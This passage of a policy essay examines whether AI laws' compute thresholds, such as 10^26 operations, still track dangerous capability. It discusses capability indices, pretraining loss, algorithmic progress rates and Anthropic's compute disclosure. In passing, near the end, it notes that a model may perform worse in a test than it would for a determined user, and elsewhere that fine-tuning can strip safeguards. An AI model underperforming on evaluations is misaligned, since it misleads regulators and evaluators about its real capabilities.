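| If false | What would have to change | The definition would miss models it exists to cover |
| How it could fail | A plausible cause, and the period considered | More efficient training, by the end of 2028 |
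| Indicator | Measure, unit and date | Number of the ten models above the line on December 31 |
| Failure point | The result that counts as failure | Two or more models below the line |
| Evidence | Data source, and who could distort it | A named capability index; developers' compute totals |
| Checker | A named body and how often it checks | An independent panel, twice a year |
| Result | Holds, failed or unknown, with the date | |
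| Response | Who must do what, and by when | The Department proposes a new definition within 90 days |

Records like this would also improve public consultation. On its *Transparency in Frontier AI Act* page, the California Department of Technology invited comments on the three definitions under review. Asking "Which leading models took fewer than 10^26 operations to train?" would probably have drawn more usable evidence than a general request for views on the term "frontier model".

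### Where to write it down

A premise in the operative part of a statute has the most force, because agencies and courts must apply it. It is also the hardest to correct, because only the legislature can amend the statute. A detail such as "nine of the ten" might be out of date before an amendment passes.

Findings and recitals have less force. The EU treaties require legal acts to state their reasons, and recitals do this. The EU's Court of Justice uses recitals to interpret the articles but has held that they are not themselves binding. In California, a court may likewise use the legislature's findings to interpret SB 53. But the finding that further legislation "may be needed" if smaller companies' models become dangerous doesn't require anyone to check whether that has happened.

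A regulator's guidance does not bind the courts, but it is easier to revise than a law and can be more candid. In its guidelines on general-purpose models, the Commission calls training compute an "imperfect proxy for generality and capabilities" while defending it as the most suitable approach for now. It also warns that its approach to companies that modify existing models may change as technology and the market evolve, but does not specify which developments would prompt a change.

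A separate public register can change as often as the evidence does, but it has no legal effect on its own, so an agency could ignore it. The most workable arrangement is probably a short statutory duty to keep the register, publish each result and respond when a premise fails. The register itself would contain the premises and numbers.

### Premises in court

If the register recorded that a premise behind the compute threshold had failed, a company could cite the entry in a lawsuit as an official admission that the law no longer made sense.

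How much a stated premise matters in the United States depends on the kind of rule. Courts uphold most economic statutes if they can think of any rational basis for them. In *FCC v. Beach Communications* (1993), the Supreme Court held that a legislature need not state its reasons or support them with evidence. Legislators can therefore safely leave a premise unstated. Stating it gives challengers a claim to dispute, but this helps them little because a court can uphold the statute on another ground. Under *United States v. Carolene Products* (1938), a challenger can show that the facts behind a statute no longer exist, but such challenges seldom succeed.

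An agency can't keep its premises hidden by leaving them unstated, because under *Motor Vehicle Manufacturers Association v. State Farm* (1983) it must examine the relevant data and explain its choice. A court can also order an agency to reconsider a rule if the agency hasn't checked whether the rule's premise still holds. In *Geller v. FCC* (1979), a federal appeals court told the Federal Communications Commission to reconsider its cable television rules, because it had adopted them to help a copyright law through Congress and Congress had since passed one.

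Even a statute can rest on an outdated premise. In *Shelby County v. Holder* (2013), the Supreme Court struck down the formula that determined which states needed federal approval to change their voting rules, because it relied on decades-old data. Congress had renewed the formula in 2006 without updating it. However, the Court applied a stricter test than economic regulations normally face, because the law treated some states differently from others.

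SB 53 could also face a stricter test because it compels companies to publish statements. In *X Corp. v. Bonta* (2024), a federal appeals court found that parts of a California law requiring social media companies to report on their content moderation probably violated the First Amendment. If a court took the same view of AI safety frameworks, the state would need evidence to justify requiring them, and a register entry marked "failed" would help a company challenging the law. The objection is strongest for SB 53 and weaker in the EU, where the Court of Justice generally judges a legislature's forecasts by the information available when it adopted the law.

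A government would be in the worst position if its register were full of failed premises and it had not responded to them. A statute could provide that its duties continue until the legislature changes them, which would settle arguments about the statute's meaning but could not block a constitutional challenge. Officials who fear lawsuits may also word premises so loosely that none can fail. An independent checker who can reject vague entries offers some protection against this.

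### Premises without a number

A register can also go wrong by listing only premises about things that are easy to count. Meyers and colleagues warn that once a law adopts a proxy, companies and authorities concentrate on whether a model crosses the threshold rather than on the risk it stands for, and some may try to game it. A register limited to premises about compute and revenue would repeat this problem.

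California's review criteria make it easier to defend a new compute threshold than a new kind of measure. The Department must consider whether developers can know before training that the law will cover them, how simple the test is, and whether outsiders can verify the result. A compute threshold does fairly well on all three, whereas a test for dangerous capabilities needs a trained model and expert evaluators. The criteria don't rule out such a test, and the committee analysis expressly allows the Department to recommend one.

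A premise should go into the register even when it has no indicator. For example, there is no public statistic for the premise that no model behind the frontier can give expert-level help with a biological weapon. The entry can still name relevant evidence, such as expert tests of models below the threshold, and the people who will give a reasoned judgement each year. If nobody has agreed to do that, the field for the checker's name should stay blank so that legislators can see which premises nobody is checking.

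## Public data that can show a premise failing

For premises that do have an indicator, a fair amount of data is already public. AI laws are about a model's ability to help cause a catastrophe, but the public data record only related things, such as scores on standard tests or the computing behind a model. The checker should therefore ask how each dataset's figures are produced, how late they arrive and which way they tend to err.

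### Putting many tests on one scale

Researchers mostly measure capability with benchmarks, which are standard sets of questions or tasks. A benchmark is saturated when the best models score near the maximum, so it can no longer measure progress. The newsletter Understanding AI traces the saturation of MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering many subjects. GPT-3 scored 43.9 percent in 2020, GPT-4 scored 86.4 percent in 2023, and GPT-4.1 scored 90.2 percent in 2025. About 6.5 percent of the questions contain errors, so a legitimate score can't go much above 93 percent, and companies have stopped reporting MMLU results.

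Other benchmarks become useless faster. CORE-Bench tests whether a model can reproduce the results of published research. Models succeeded about 20 percent of the time in 2024 and saturated the test 15 months later, according to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*. Illinois's audit duties start almost 18 months after its AI law was signed, so a benchmark named in that law could have become useless before any auditor applied it.

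Epoch AI's answer is to combine many benchmarks in the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, set out the method. Each model has a capability, C, and each benchmark has a difficulty, D, on the same scale. A benchmark also has a slope, α, which describes how sharply scores rise as models improve. The predicted score is:

score = σ(α(C − D)), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x))

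The function σ is an S-shaped curve that turns any number into a fraction between 0 and 1. A model whose capability equals a benchmark's difficulty should score 50 percent on it.

Suppose there are two tests, both with a slope of 1, and the easy one has a difficulty of 0. Model A takes only the easy test and scores 62 percent, which puts its capability at 0.5. Model B scores 82 percent on the easy test, which puts its capability at 1.5, and 18 percent on the hard test. The curve gives a score of 18 percent when a model's capability is 1.5 below a test's difficulty, so the hard test has a difficulty of 3. Model C takes only the hard test and scores 62 percent, which puts its capability at 3.5. Models A and C have no test in common, but B's results on both tests place them on the same scale.

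Real scores never fit together this neatly, so software looks for the values that give the smallest overall error. Ho and colleagues used 1,324 scores from 179 models and 38 benchmarks, about a fifth of the possible pairings. They left out any model with results on three or fewer benchmarks, so a new model can't be included until several testers have tried it. The formula doesn't determine the zero point or the size of a unit, so they gave one easy benchmark, WinoGrande, a difficulty of 0 and a slope of 1. The public index uses a different scale, with Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150.

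Faults in the data affect the index. Some scores come from Epoch AI's own tests and others from outside sources that set up their tests differently. The newest benchmarks probably look harder than they are, because few models have done well on them yet. A single number also hides specialization. Claude models do better than the formula predicts on a coding benchmark and worse on one that involves images. Google DeepMind paid for the research and employed two of its five authors, which would matter if a law used the index to decide Google's duties. But the researchers published their code, so a regulator could rerun the calculation.

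### What the order of models can show

In the example, the gap between models B and C is twice the gap between A and B. That result depends on assuming that both tests have a slope of 1. If the hard test had a slope of 2, model C would be at 2.5 and the two gaps would be equal. With more overlapping results, researchers can estimate the slopes instead of assuming them, but they still have to assume that every benchmark follows the same S-curve. Real benchmarks follow it only roughly. Unlike the metre, a unit of capability has no outside standard.

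Evidence that AI progress has sped up is disputed. Epoch AI calculates that the best ECI score rose by about 8 points a year before April 2024 and about 15 points a year afterwards, with the change coming roughly when developers began training models to reason at length. *nostalgebraist's Shortform* (2024), a running thread of comments by a pseudonymous writer, argued in November 2026 that the industry as a whole did not change pace. On this account, progress sped up once at OpenAI, in 2024, and once at Anthropic, in late 2025, and whichever company was improving faster set the trend. Testers also introduced many reasoning benchmarks in 2024, which may have exaggerated the gains of models built to reason.

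Ho and colleagues tested how well their method detects changes in the pace of progress. In simulated data with a moderate amount of noise, it detected a doubling of the pace within two or three months. But when they simulated steady progress, it falsely detected an acceleration in 38 percent of cases on average. They recommend using it to flag possible accelerations for further investigation.

The order of the models is more robust. In the example, C stays above B and B above A whichever slope is right. Order is enough to count how many of the ten best models fall below a compute threshold. It is also enough to measure follower lag, the number of months between the first company reaching a score and a second one reaching it, because the lag has a natural unit even though the score doesn't. Premises about capability should therefore be stated as ranks, counts and dates rather than points on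 an index.

Even ranks are uncertain when models have close scores. In a version of Epoch AI's table that runs to December 2025, OpenAI's o3 is tenth with 146.8 points and Claude Sonnet 4.5 is eleventh with 146.4, but each score has an error range of five points or more. If a premise concerns the ten highest-scoring models, the checker could recount with each model that has a close score swapped in, and record "unknown" if the answer changes. The record should also name the version of the index, because new data can shift old scores.

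### Hours, averages and leaked questions

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, measures a model's time horizon, which is the length of task the model completes half the time, counted in the hours a human professional would need. The number depends on the people METR timed and the tasks it chose, mostly well-defined ones in software and research. According to Anthropic, METR found in 2026 that Claude Mythos Preview could work for "at least" 16 hours, which was near the limit of what METR could measure without new tasks. Nobody could use this measure to check a premise such as "no model can complete a 40-hour task" until METR built longer tasks.

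The time horizon is only partly independent of the ECI. Ho and colleagues predicted the logarithm of a model's horizon from its capability score with an R² of 0.85, where 1 is a perfect fit. If both measures start rising faster at once, the cause could be a real change in the models or a flaw the tests share.

Artificial Analysis, a benchmarking firm, runs its own set of tests on each model and averages the results. The average is easier to understand than a fitted curve and doesn't mix results from different set-ups, but scores from before and after the firm replaces a saturated test aren't comparable. Government institutes in Britain and the United States also test models, sometimes before release. They can examine dangerous skills that public benchmarks avoid, but they choose which results to publish, so their reports don't yet form a complete series.

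All these measures become less accurate if a model has already seen the questions. Developers train models on text from the internet, which can include test questions or close copies, so a rising score may partly reflect memory. Developers can also tune a model to a popular test. According to Weights & Biases, a software company, OpenAI dealt with the risk of leaked questions for GPT-4.5 by testing it on internal code kept out of the training data, but outsiders can't check the result. For legal purposes, the best test would be one kept secret by an organization that doesn't sell AI models.

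### Estimating compute from outside

Epoch AI also maintains a database of models with estimates of their training compute. If a developer publishes a model's size and the amount of training data, outsiders can estimate the compute themselves, because pre-training takes about six operations per parameter for each token (a word or part of a word). A model with one trillion parameters and 20 trillion tokens of training data would take 6 × 10^12 × (2 × 10^13), or 1.2 × 10^26, operations. However, many recent models use only a fraction of their parameters for each token, and outsiders who don't know the fraction will overestimate the compute if they count every parameter.

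Without those figures, an outsider can estimate the total from the hardware. Fifty thousand chips, each rated at 10^15 operations per second, would perform about 1.04 × 10^26 operations in 60 days at 40 percent of full speed. At 30 percent, they would perform 7.8 × 10^25, and the model would fall outside all three state laws. An outsider rarely knows the true percentage, let alone how much computing the later training stages used.

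These errors matter less for a trend than for a threshold. In 2024, Epoch AI estimated that the training compute of frontier models had grown about fourfold a year since 2018. If every estimate behind that figure were double the true value, the growth rate would be the same, but many models would be wrongly counted as above a fixed threshold. There is some evidence of such a bias. Sam McCandlish, Anthropic's chief architect, wrote in December 2026 that people often overestimate the compute behind the company's models, as the Chinese outlet 机器之心 reported in *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026). Anthropic disclosed that most of its 2026 models were below 10^26 operations, which outside estimates could not establish.

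### Measures from inside the companies

Public indices generally cover only models that outsiders can test. The charts Anthropic published in December include three unreleased models, from August, September and November 2026, and 机器之心 notes that the November model scored well above the company's best released model. An unreleased model could therefore make a premise about the frontier false months before any public index showed it.

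Companies have started to publish some internal measures voluntarily. Anthropic released a set in September 2026, as Wheatley (2026) reported in *Anthropic details practical metrics to help monitor the speed of AI development*. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* covers how much of its AI research AI itself performs, how well the company oversees AI agents, and how it divides its compute between uses. The first measure bears on whether developers could soon improve models much faster without larger training runs. But Anthropic chose the definitions and supplied the numbers. It plans to give evaluators from several outside organizations access to check them.

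A research proposal, *Measuring AI R&D Automation*, recommends a wider set of measures, including how researchers divide their time and what share of research spending goes to equipment rather than staff. It argues that no single measure tracks automation reliably. The equipment share, for example, would rise if AI replaced researchers, but it would also rise if chips became more expensive.

METR's work at Anthropic shows that a company's own account can be incomplete. After examining internal data and interviewing staff for about 11 weeks, METR concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier. It also judged that the company's public risk report from August had understated the acceleration (Chan and Huamani, 2026, *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*). The estimate is rough. According to Globaia's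 summary, METR would not have been surprised by a factor of 1.3 or 3.

Readers can't check that conclusion. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence the evaluators found most informative, to avoid helping competitors. METR had secured the right to reveal that there were redactions and whether its findings depended on them, information that an ordinary company report doesn't give.

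### Pretraining loss

In November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist argued in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026) that developers should compare their models by pretraining loss, which does not rely on test questions. Pretraining loss measures how badly a model predicts text it hasn't seen. For each token, the loss is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the token that came next, and the reported figure is the average. A model that always gave the right token a 50 percent chance would have a loss of 0.69, and one that always gave it a 40 percent chance would have a loss of 0.92. Perplexity is e raised to the power of the loss, so it contains the same information.

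Loss has no maximum score for models to approach, and it falls smoothly as pre-training improves. OpenAI published the loss of 13 models on text from its own codebase. According to the summary by overfeed.news, *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026), GPT-3.5 had a loss of about 0.99 and GPT-4 about 0.91, and a model at about 0.76 began to produce groundbreaking mathematics. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra and Denain (2026) calculate that loss fell by about 0.022 a year until early 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, about seven times as fast.

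The same data are a strong reason not to rely on loss alone. Don't Worry About the Vase's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026) points out that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, released almost three years apart, had similar losses. Over that period the ECI rose from about 126 to 152. A regulator watching only loss would have concluded that OpenAI had barely progressed. The post also notes that OpenAI used a small test set and that the philosopher Toby Ord suspects the recent acceleration is partly an artefact of measurement, though the blog's author doubts this.

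Kaplan published Anthropic's own loss curve in reply, and gave three reasons against a limit based only on loss. One is that loss leaves out reinforcement learning. Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet had almost the same loss but scored 130, 133 and 140 on Anthropic's internal version of the ECI. GPT-4.5 had a lower loss than o3 but scored 137, against 149 for o3, so loss can put even the order of two models the wrong way round. (The internal index uses mostly private benchmarks, and its scores are not comparable with Epoch AI's, according to a page of third-party notes titled *Epoch AI*.)

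Kaplan's second reason is that a developer could change the figure by rearranging its training or the test format. The third is that a cap on loss would push companies towards reinforcement learning, which could be a more dangerous way to gain capability. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) adds that companies could spend the time under a cap finding better training methods.

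These objections apply mainly to using loss as a limit, and less to using it as a warning sign. Nobody would have to stop training when the sign appeared, so companies would have less reason to manipulate it. A sudden fall in one company's loss is a good reason to investigate, but a flat loss doesn't show that progress has stopped, because the company may be making its gains elsewhere. Losses can't yet be compared between companies, since each company measures loss with its own code and text.

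### Which measures could carry legal weight

How good a measure has to be depends on how the law uses it. If a reading only requires an agency to review a rule, a false alarm wastes some staff time. If it determines which companies have duties, an error could lead to an audit of the wrong company or exempt a dangerous model.

| Measure | Could it prompt a review? | Could it decide whom a law covers? | What developers would have to disclose |
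|---|---|---|---|
| Rank on a public capability index | Yes | No, since close ranks are uncertain | Scores of models in internal use |
| Time horizon | Yes, while the tasks are long enough | No | Access to unreleased models |
| Outside estimate of training compute | Yes, if far from the threshold | No | The actual total |
| Compute total checked by an auditor | Yes | Yes, as a measure of compute | The total, counted as the law counts it |
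| Pretraining loss | Yes, after a sharp fall | No | Loss on a common test set |
| AI's share of research work | Only after outside checks | No | Data and definitions, to an auditor |

Ranks on a public index are good enough to start with, because outsiders can reproduce them and no single developer controls them. Compute totals and the scores of internal models need mandatory disclosure, because outsiders can't reliably reconstruct them. Noahpinion's *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy* calls current public disclosure about AI development minimal and proposes more transparency about general AI progress and the automation of research.

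A law could combine the two kinds of measure by requiring every developer with a model in the top 20 of a named index to give the regulator that model's compute total. A company included by mistake would only have to file one extra form. The requirement would reach developers below the compute threshold, who currently do not have to report that a leading model took less than 10^26 operations. It could also cover unreleased models that developers use internally, if they score high enough on the same tests to rank in the top 20.

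Companies would object that publishing exact totals helps their competitors, and some of this information probably should go only to regulators or auditors, as *Measuring AI R&D Automation* suggests. But to check whether nine of the ten leading models are above the threshold, the public needs only a yes or no for each model.

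## The premise that risk rises with training compute

A developer's compute total matters in law only because lawmakers took it as a sign of danger. They assumed that a model trained with more than a fixed amount of compute is much more likely to be able to help cause a catastrophe than a model trained with less. This assumption holds only if more training compute produces a more capable model and a more capable model is more dangerous.

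Either belief can be false while the other is true. If a company matches the best models with a tenth of the compute, capable models may still be dangerous, but compute no longer shows who has them. If a huge training run yields a model that excels at mathematics and knows nothing about pathogens, the compute has produced capability without much of the danger that the law addresses.

### The case for counting compute

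The best defence of the premise is still *Training Compute Thresholds*, the 2024 paper by Heim and Koessler. They start from scaling laws, which are measured patterns in how a model's prediction error falls as developers add training compute. Lower error usually comes with more capability. They give two reasons why capability brings risk. Many skills are dual-use, so a model that can find a software flaw for the program's owner can also find it for a thief. People also rely more heavily on capable models, so any failure does more harm.

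Compute is also practical to regulate, since a developer can estimate it early and an outsider can verify it. A cloud company, for example, can confirm how much compute a customer used without seeing the customer's code or data.

A training compute threshold is also hard to game. A developer who uses less compute to stay under it will normally end up with a weaker model, which is roughly the law's purpose. A revenue threshold doesn't work this way, because a company can earn less without its models becoming any safer. But the argument for compute holds only while the model's design and training algorithm stay the same, and developers keep improving both.

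Heim and Koessler recommended using training compute only as a first filter, not as a measure of danger. They wanted tests of a model's capabilities to help determine which precautions it needs. They knew that better algorithms would weaken the connection between compute and risk, but thought this might happen gradually.

### How fast the requirement falls

Algorithmic progress, in this context, means any improvement in method that lets a developer reach the same capability with less training compute. Suppose the compute needed for a fixed capability falls g-fold each year. A capability that takes C operations today will then take, after t years:

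C / g^t

If the compute needed for a given capability falls by a factor of g each year, a tenfold fall takes ln 10 / ln g years. If g is 6, a capability that only models at the American threshold of 10^26 operations can reach today would be available at the European threshold of 10^25 about 15 months later. After two years, it would take about 2.8 × 10^24 operations.

The sixfold figure comes from Ho and colleagues, who combined their capability scores with estimates of training compute. They assumed that capability equals k log F + b, where F is training compute, k is how much a model gains from extra compute, and b is the quality of its algorithms. To measure k, they needed models that differed in compute but shared the same training recipe. They had enough data on three families, Meta's Llama, Llama 2 and Llama 3.1, and the average k was 0.168. Among leading models, b rose by 0.297 a year.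 The compute needed to reach a given capability therefore falls each year by a factor of e^(0.297/0.168), or about 6.

The weak point is k, because a small change in it has a large effect on the answer. The estimated yearly saving is fourfold using Llama 2 alone and twentyfold using Llama 3.1 alone. Ho and colleagues could not explain the difference, and their full range runs from 1 (no progress) to 50. When they followed the most efficient models instead of the most capable ones, their central estimate rose to 9.

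Other researchers disagree at least as widely. *The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026) cites estimates from 3 to 60. The highest comes from a LessWrong post, *catch up algorithmic progress might actually be 60 per year*, about how much less compute later models need to match an existing capability. A critic replied that some of the starting points, such as Grok 3, had been trained with a great deal of compute to make up for inefficient methods, so later developers could easily match them with less. That is a fair objection to using 60 as an estimate of progress at the frontier, but a regulator who wants to know when a model with a dangerous capability could be trained with less compute than the threshold needs a catch-up rate, preferably one measured from efficient starting points.

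Similar estimates can also mislead, because they do not confirm one another if they measure different quantities. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* considers three published results in which the compute or cost requirement halves every 8, 6 and 7½ months, which means it falls by factors of about 2.8, 4 and 3 a year. Two concern training, and the third concerns the cost of running a model. The essay attributes most of the third result to small models that learned from larger ones.

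| Yearly fall (g) | Basis | What 10^26 becomes after two years | Time for a tenfold fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | Lowest estimate cited by Barnett | 1.1 × 10^25 | 25 months |
| 6 | Ho and colleagues, central estimate | 2.8 × 10^24 | 15 months |
| 9 | Ho and colleagues, most efficient models | 1.2 × 10^24 | 13 months |
| 20 | Ho and colleagues, Llama 3.1 only | 2.5 × 10^23 | 9 months |
| 60 | Highest estimate cited by Barnett | 2.8 × 10^22 | 7 months |

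After two years, the highest and lowest rows of the table differ by a factor of 400, so the formula is too imprecise to predict when a particular capability will need little compute. It is more useful for deciding how often to review a threshold. Even at the slowest rate, the compute needed for a capability falls from the American threshold nearly to the European one within two years.

The formula also assumes that g is the same for small and large training runs. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, explains why it may not be. He gives an example, with invented numbers, of a technique that improves efficiency by a factor of 1.1 in a run of 10^20 operations and by a factor of 4 in a run of 10^25. If many techniques behave this way, the requirement could fall quickly at first and then more slowly as it approaches the amounts of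 compute that small groups can afford.

The value of g can also change over time. If developers made two years of progress in one, at a rate of sixfold a year, g would be 36 and a tenfold fall would take less than eight months. METR found a speed-up of roughly this size in Anthropic's work on well-specified tasks and attributed 80 percent of it to AI. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, puts AI's share below half, arguing that a company with more productive researchers would also buy more computing for their experiments. AI's share affects the forecast because a chip shortage could slow progress more if that progress depends on experiments than if it depends on AI labour.

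### Capability from outside pre-training

In 2024, Heim and Koessler recommended counting only pre-training compute. Later stages usually added about 1 percent to the total, and the most they knew of was about 14 percent, apart from one small robotics model. But they also cited evidence that improvements made after pre-training could be worth as much as a 5- to 20-fold increase in training compute. Suppose a developer spends 2 × 10^25 operations on pre-training and 2 × 10^23 on improvements worth a tenfold increase. The model would perform like one trained with 2 × 10^26 operations, but its total training compute would be 2.02 × 10^25.

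Reinforcement learning has since made this gap easy to see. oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026) lists almost identical pretraining losses for three OpenAI models, about 0.904 for GPT-4o and o1 and about 0.902 for o3. On Anthropic's internal capability index, they score 127, 142.5 and 149 respectively. Pretraining explains almost none of that difference. The state laws count the compute used for reinforcement learning, so a developer cannot hide a large amount of it there. But an operation used for reinforcement learning may add more capability than one used for pretraining, and the laws count them equally.

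The o1 and o3 models also use more compute on each answer, and none of the thresholds count that compute. Ansari gives a hypothetical example of a capability that takes 10^26 training operations in a model that answers in a single pass. A model that tries the problem many times, or reasons about it at length, might need only 10^24, but running it would take more compute. Barnett adds that dangerous amounts of inference might require large computing clusters, which governments could monitor, though the state AI laws do not provide for such monitoring.

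Distillation is another way to reach a given capability with a lower compute total. Suppose a model trained with 3 × 10^26 operations produces the training examples for a student model, which takes 5 × 10^24 to train. California would count only the 5 × 10^24 for the student, while the European count would add the compute used to generate the examples. Ho and colleagues left distilled models out of their efficiency estimates because the extra compute behind them complicates the comparison, so their sixfold figure omits one of the least compute-intensive ways to catch up.

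A company can also start from a model that someone else has trained, so the state laws add the compute from the original training run to that of any later modifications. If a company takes an open-weight model that used 9 × 10^25 operations and adds 2 × 10^25 of reinforcement learning, the total is 1.1 × 10^26 and the company becomes a frontier developer. The company can't calculate this total if the original developer never published a figure. The total is also a poor measure of changes in danger, since fine-tuning can remove a model's safeguards while adding very little compute.

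### What Anthropic disclosed

The clearest evidence against the 10^26 threshold is Anthropic's disclosure on December 4, 2026, that most of that year's Claude models, including some that advanced the frontier, used less training compute than the threshold, in many cases considerably less.

Anthropic's Sam McCandlish concluded that compute tracks progress at the frontier less closely than people had expected, and that a rule based only on 10^26 FLOPs of training compute can miss capable models. For example, he said that relying on this threshold had left an incident involving Hugging Face, a platform where developers share models, outside the scope of regulation, according to IT之家's Chinese-language report *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026).

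In early 2025, Anthropic told Ethan Mollick, a business professor who writes about AI, that Claude 3.7 Sonnet was not a 10^26 FLOP model and had cost a few tens of millions of dollars to train. Mollick added, in a note that the software developer Simon Willison quoted on his blog, that future models would be much bigger. Many of them evidently still stayed below 10^26 FLOP.

The disclosure covers only one company, which believes that it trains more efficiently than its competitors, so another developer might need more than 10^26 operations to build an equally capable model. It also covers only "most" models, and Vladimir Nesov, in his reply to backslashN, thinks the exceptions could include Anthropic's strongest models, Mythos and Fable. Anthropic did not publish a list of compute totals, so nobody can use the statement to check whether nine of the year's ten best models were above the threshold.

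Nesov's reply also shows how far off an informed outsider's estimate can be. He had guessed that the Opus 4 models took about 3 × 10^26 operations, and he now uses a figure about a quarter as large. But he doesn't conclude that compute has stopped mattering. If Fable 5.0 took 3 × 10^26 operations and newer methods are three times as efficient, matching it would still take about 10^26 operations.

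The disclosure also does not refute the broader claim that a developer who uses more compute, with the same methods, gets a better model. McCandlish still calls compute an important foundation of AI research. The problem is using one fixed number for companies whose methods differ and keep improving.

### From capability to danger

The belief that more capable models are more dangerous has had less scrutiny, partly because it is much harder to test. According to Barnett, a compute threshold works only if advanced models require large, monitored clusters to train and any model trained below the threshold is harmless. He is discussing an international ban on large training runs, which would be far stricter than any current law, but a reporting law that requires nothing of developers below the threshold would also miss any harmful models they train.

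*Small models, big threats* (2026) argues that this condition already fails for some harms. It estimates the compute needed for several campaigns of "societal harm" and finds that existing limits on access to computing would permit them. This does not show that small models can cause a catastrophe as California defines it, because a campaign can do serious damage without killing 50 people or destroying $1 billion of property.

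As Heim and Koessler mention, danger also depends on how many malicious actors there are, how capable they are, and how well society can cope with an attack. Without any change to its weights, a model that finds software flaws becomes less dangerous if companies repair them faster, and may become more dangerous if a terrorist group recruits a trained biologist.

These complications matter a great deal if lawmakers want to cover every model above a fixed level of danger, and less if they want to cover only the most advanced models of the day. Suppose training a model with a dangerous capability takes 10^26 operations today, that requirement falls sixfold a year, and the largest training runs grow fourfold a year from the same starting point. After two years, the largest runs take 1.6 × 10^27 operations, and the dangerous capability takes 2.8 × 10^24. A threshold that tracks the largest runs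 would have to rise and one that tracks the dangerous capability would have to fall, leaving them nearly 600 times apart.

### Counting the mistakes

Two rates describe how well a threshold works. The miss rate is the share of dangerous models that fall below it. The over-capture rate is the share of models above it that are not dangerous. Suppose there are 20 models, of which six could help cause a catastrophe:

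| Threshold | Models covered | Dangerous models covered | Miss rate | Over-capture rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10^27 | 2 | 2 | 4 of 6 (67%) | 0 of 2 (0%) |
| 10^26 | 8 | 4 | 2 of 6 (33%) | 4 of 8 (50%) |
| 10^25 | 15 | 5 | 1 of 6 (17%) | 10 of 15 (67%) |

In this example, moving the threshold reduces one kind of mistake and increases the other. Now suppose the threshold stays at 10^26 for a year and two small companies each use better algorithms to build a dangerous model below it. The miss rate rises from 33 to 50 percent, because four of the eight dangerous models now fall below the threshold. The over-capture rate stays at 50 percent.

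Nobody can calculate the true miss rate today, because that would require dangerous-capability tests on every model below the threshold. If developers disclosed their models' training compute, a regulator could instead count how many of the top 20 models on a public index fall below the threshold. This count would measure only how well the law covers the frontier.

The AI Act provides a remedy for each kind of mistake. A developer can contest its model's classification, but according to the law firm Orrick's *EU Commission* (2025), the developer bears the burden of proof and the Commission considers how far the model exceeds the threshold. If the developer loses, the model counts as a systemic risk from the moment it met the conditions, so objecting does not delay the classification. The Commission may also designate models that the presumption does not cover, according to its guidelines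 (reproduced in PPC Land, 2025), but this power is only useful if somebody brings such a model to its attention. California's law gives no agency a similar power.

### Alternatives to the present threshold

Lowering the threshold is the simplest response, and Anthropic has proposed a threshold of 10^25 for large developers since June 2026. If algorithms improve sixfold a year, a tenfold cut offsets about 15 months of progress, and then the same problem returns. *Small models, big threats* warns that low limits would disrupt ordinary work such as spam detection, call transcription and protein research. That objection is strong against rules that restrict access to computing, but much weaker against the state laws, which require reports and cover only foundation models. A specialized spam filter would be exempt from those laws however much compute it used.

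People who want international limits on AI training do not agree on a number either. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) compares eight proposals, four of which specify thresholds. Their thresholds for prohibiting training range from 10^24 to 10^27 operations, and their thresholds for requiring a licence or monitoring go as low as 10^22. The thousandfold range for prohibition suggests that nobody can reliably determine how much compute corresponds to a given level of danger.

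Capability tests measure something much closer to danger than compute does, but they come late, because the developer may already be using a model by the time anyone can test it. A model may also perform worse in a test than it would for a determined user. If regulators use compute to decide which models to test, Anthropic's disclosure suggests that they need a second criterion, such as a high rank on a public index, to catch strong models with low compute totals.

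Heim and Koessler also discuss effective compute, which adjusts a training total for better algorithms. Under the formula above, if algorithms improve sixfold a year, a model trained with 3 × 10^25 operations after two years has an effective total of about 1.1 × 10^27 by the standards of the starting year. If they improve threefold a year, the effective total is only 2.7 × 10^26. Effective compute would solve the problem if g were known, but it isn't, so two experts could disagree by a factor of four about the same model.

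A law could instead base a developer's duties on everything it does. Dean and Larsen (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, propose that each company log all its computing by purpose, model and chip type, and publish the share that goes to improving capabilities. They aim to verify an agreed slowdown, but the same records would help determine which developers a law covers. A company that builds strong models in small training runs may still use a lot of computing on experiments, which a company-wide total would include. Dean and Larsen acknowledge that their basic method is open to manipulation, and argue that stronger auditing could limit the error to about 6 percent. A company-wide measure would still miss a small group that fine-tunes someone else's model.

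Inference compute would be a poor replacement for the training compute threshold because it mostly measures how heavily a model is used. A homework helper with 100 million users can use more compute than one person's attempt to design a weapon. Ansari therefore looks at monitoring and controlling how people use models, and finds that commercial technology already supports 15 of 20 possible mechanisms. None is adequate against a capable government that runs the model itself, and monitoring individual requests intrudes on users' privacy far more than measuring the compute used in a training run.

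Each alternative has a weakness that compute does not share, so it makes more sense to use one alongside the compute threshold than to replace the threshold. With a compute threshold, a regulator can learn about a large model before it exists. A capability ranking can help the regulator identify strong models trained with less compute, but only after someone has tested them.

### Counting and updating the total

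If the law keeps using compute, someone has to decide which compute to count. The European Commission's in-house science service, the Joint Research Centre (JRC), commissioned a study of this question, *Training Compute Thresholds* (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025), which appears in *Collection of External Scientific Studies on General-Purpose AI Models*. Its recommendations are the authors' own, not the Commission's position. The study shares its main title and one author, Lennart Heim, with the 2024 paper.

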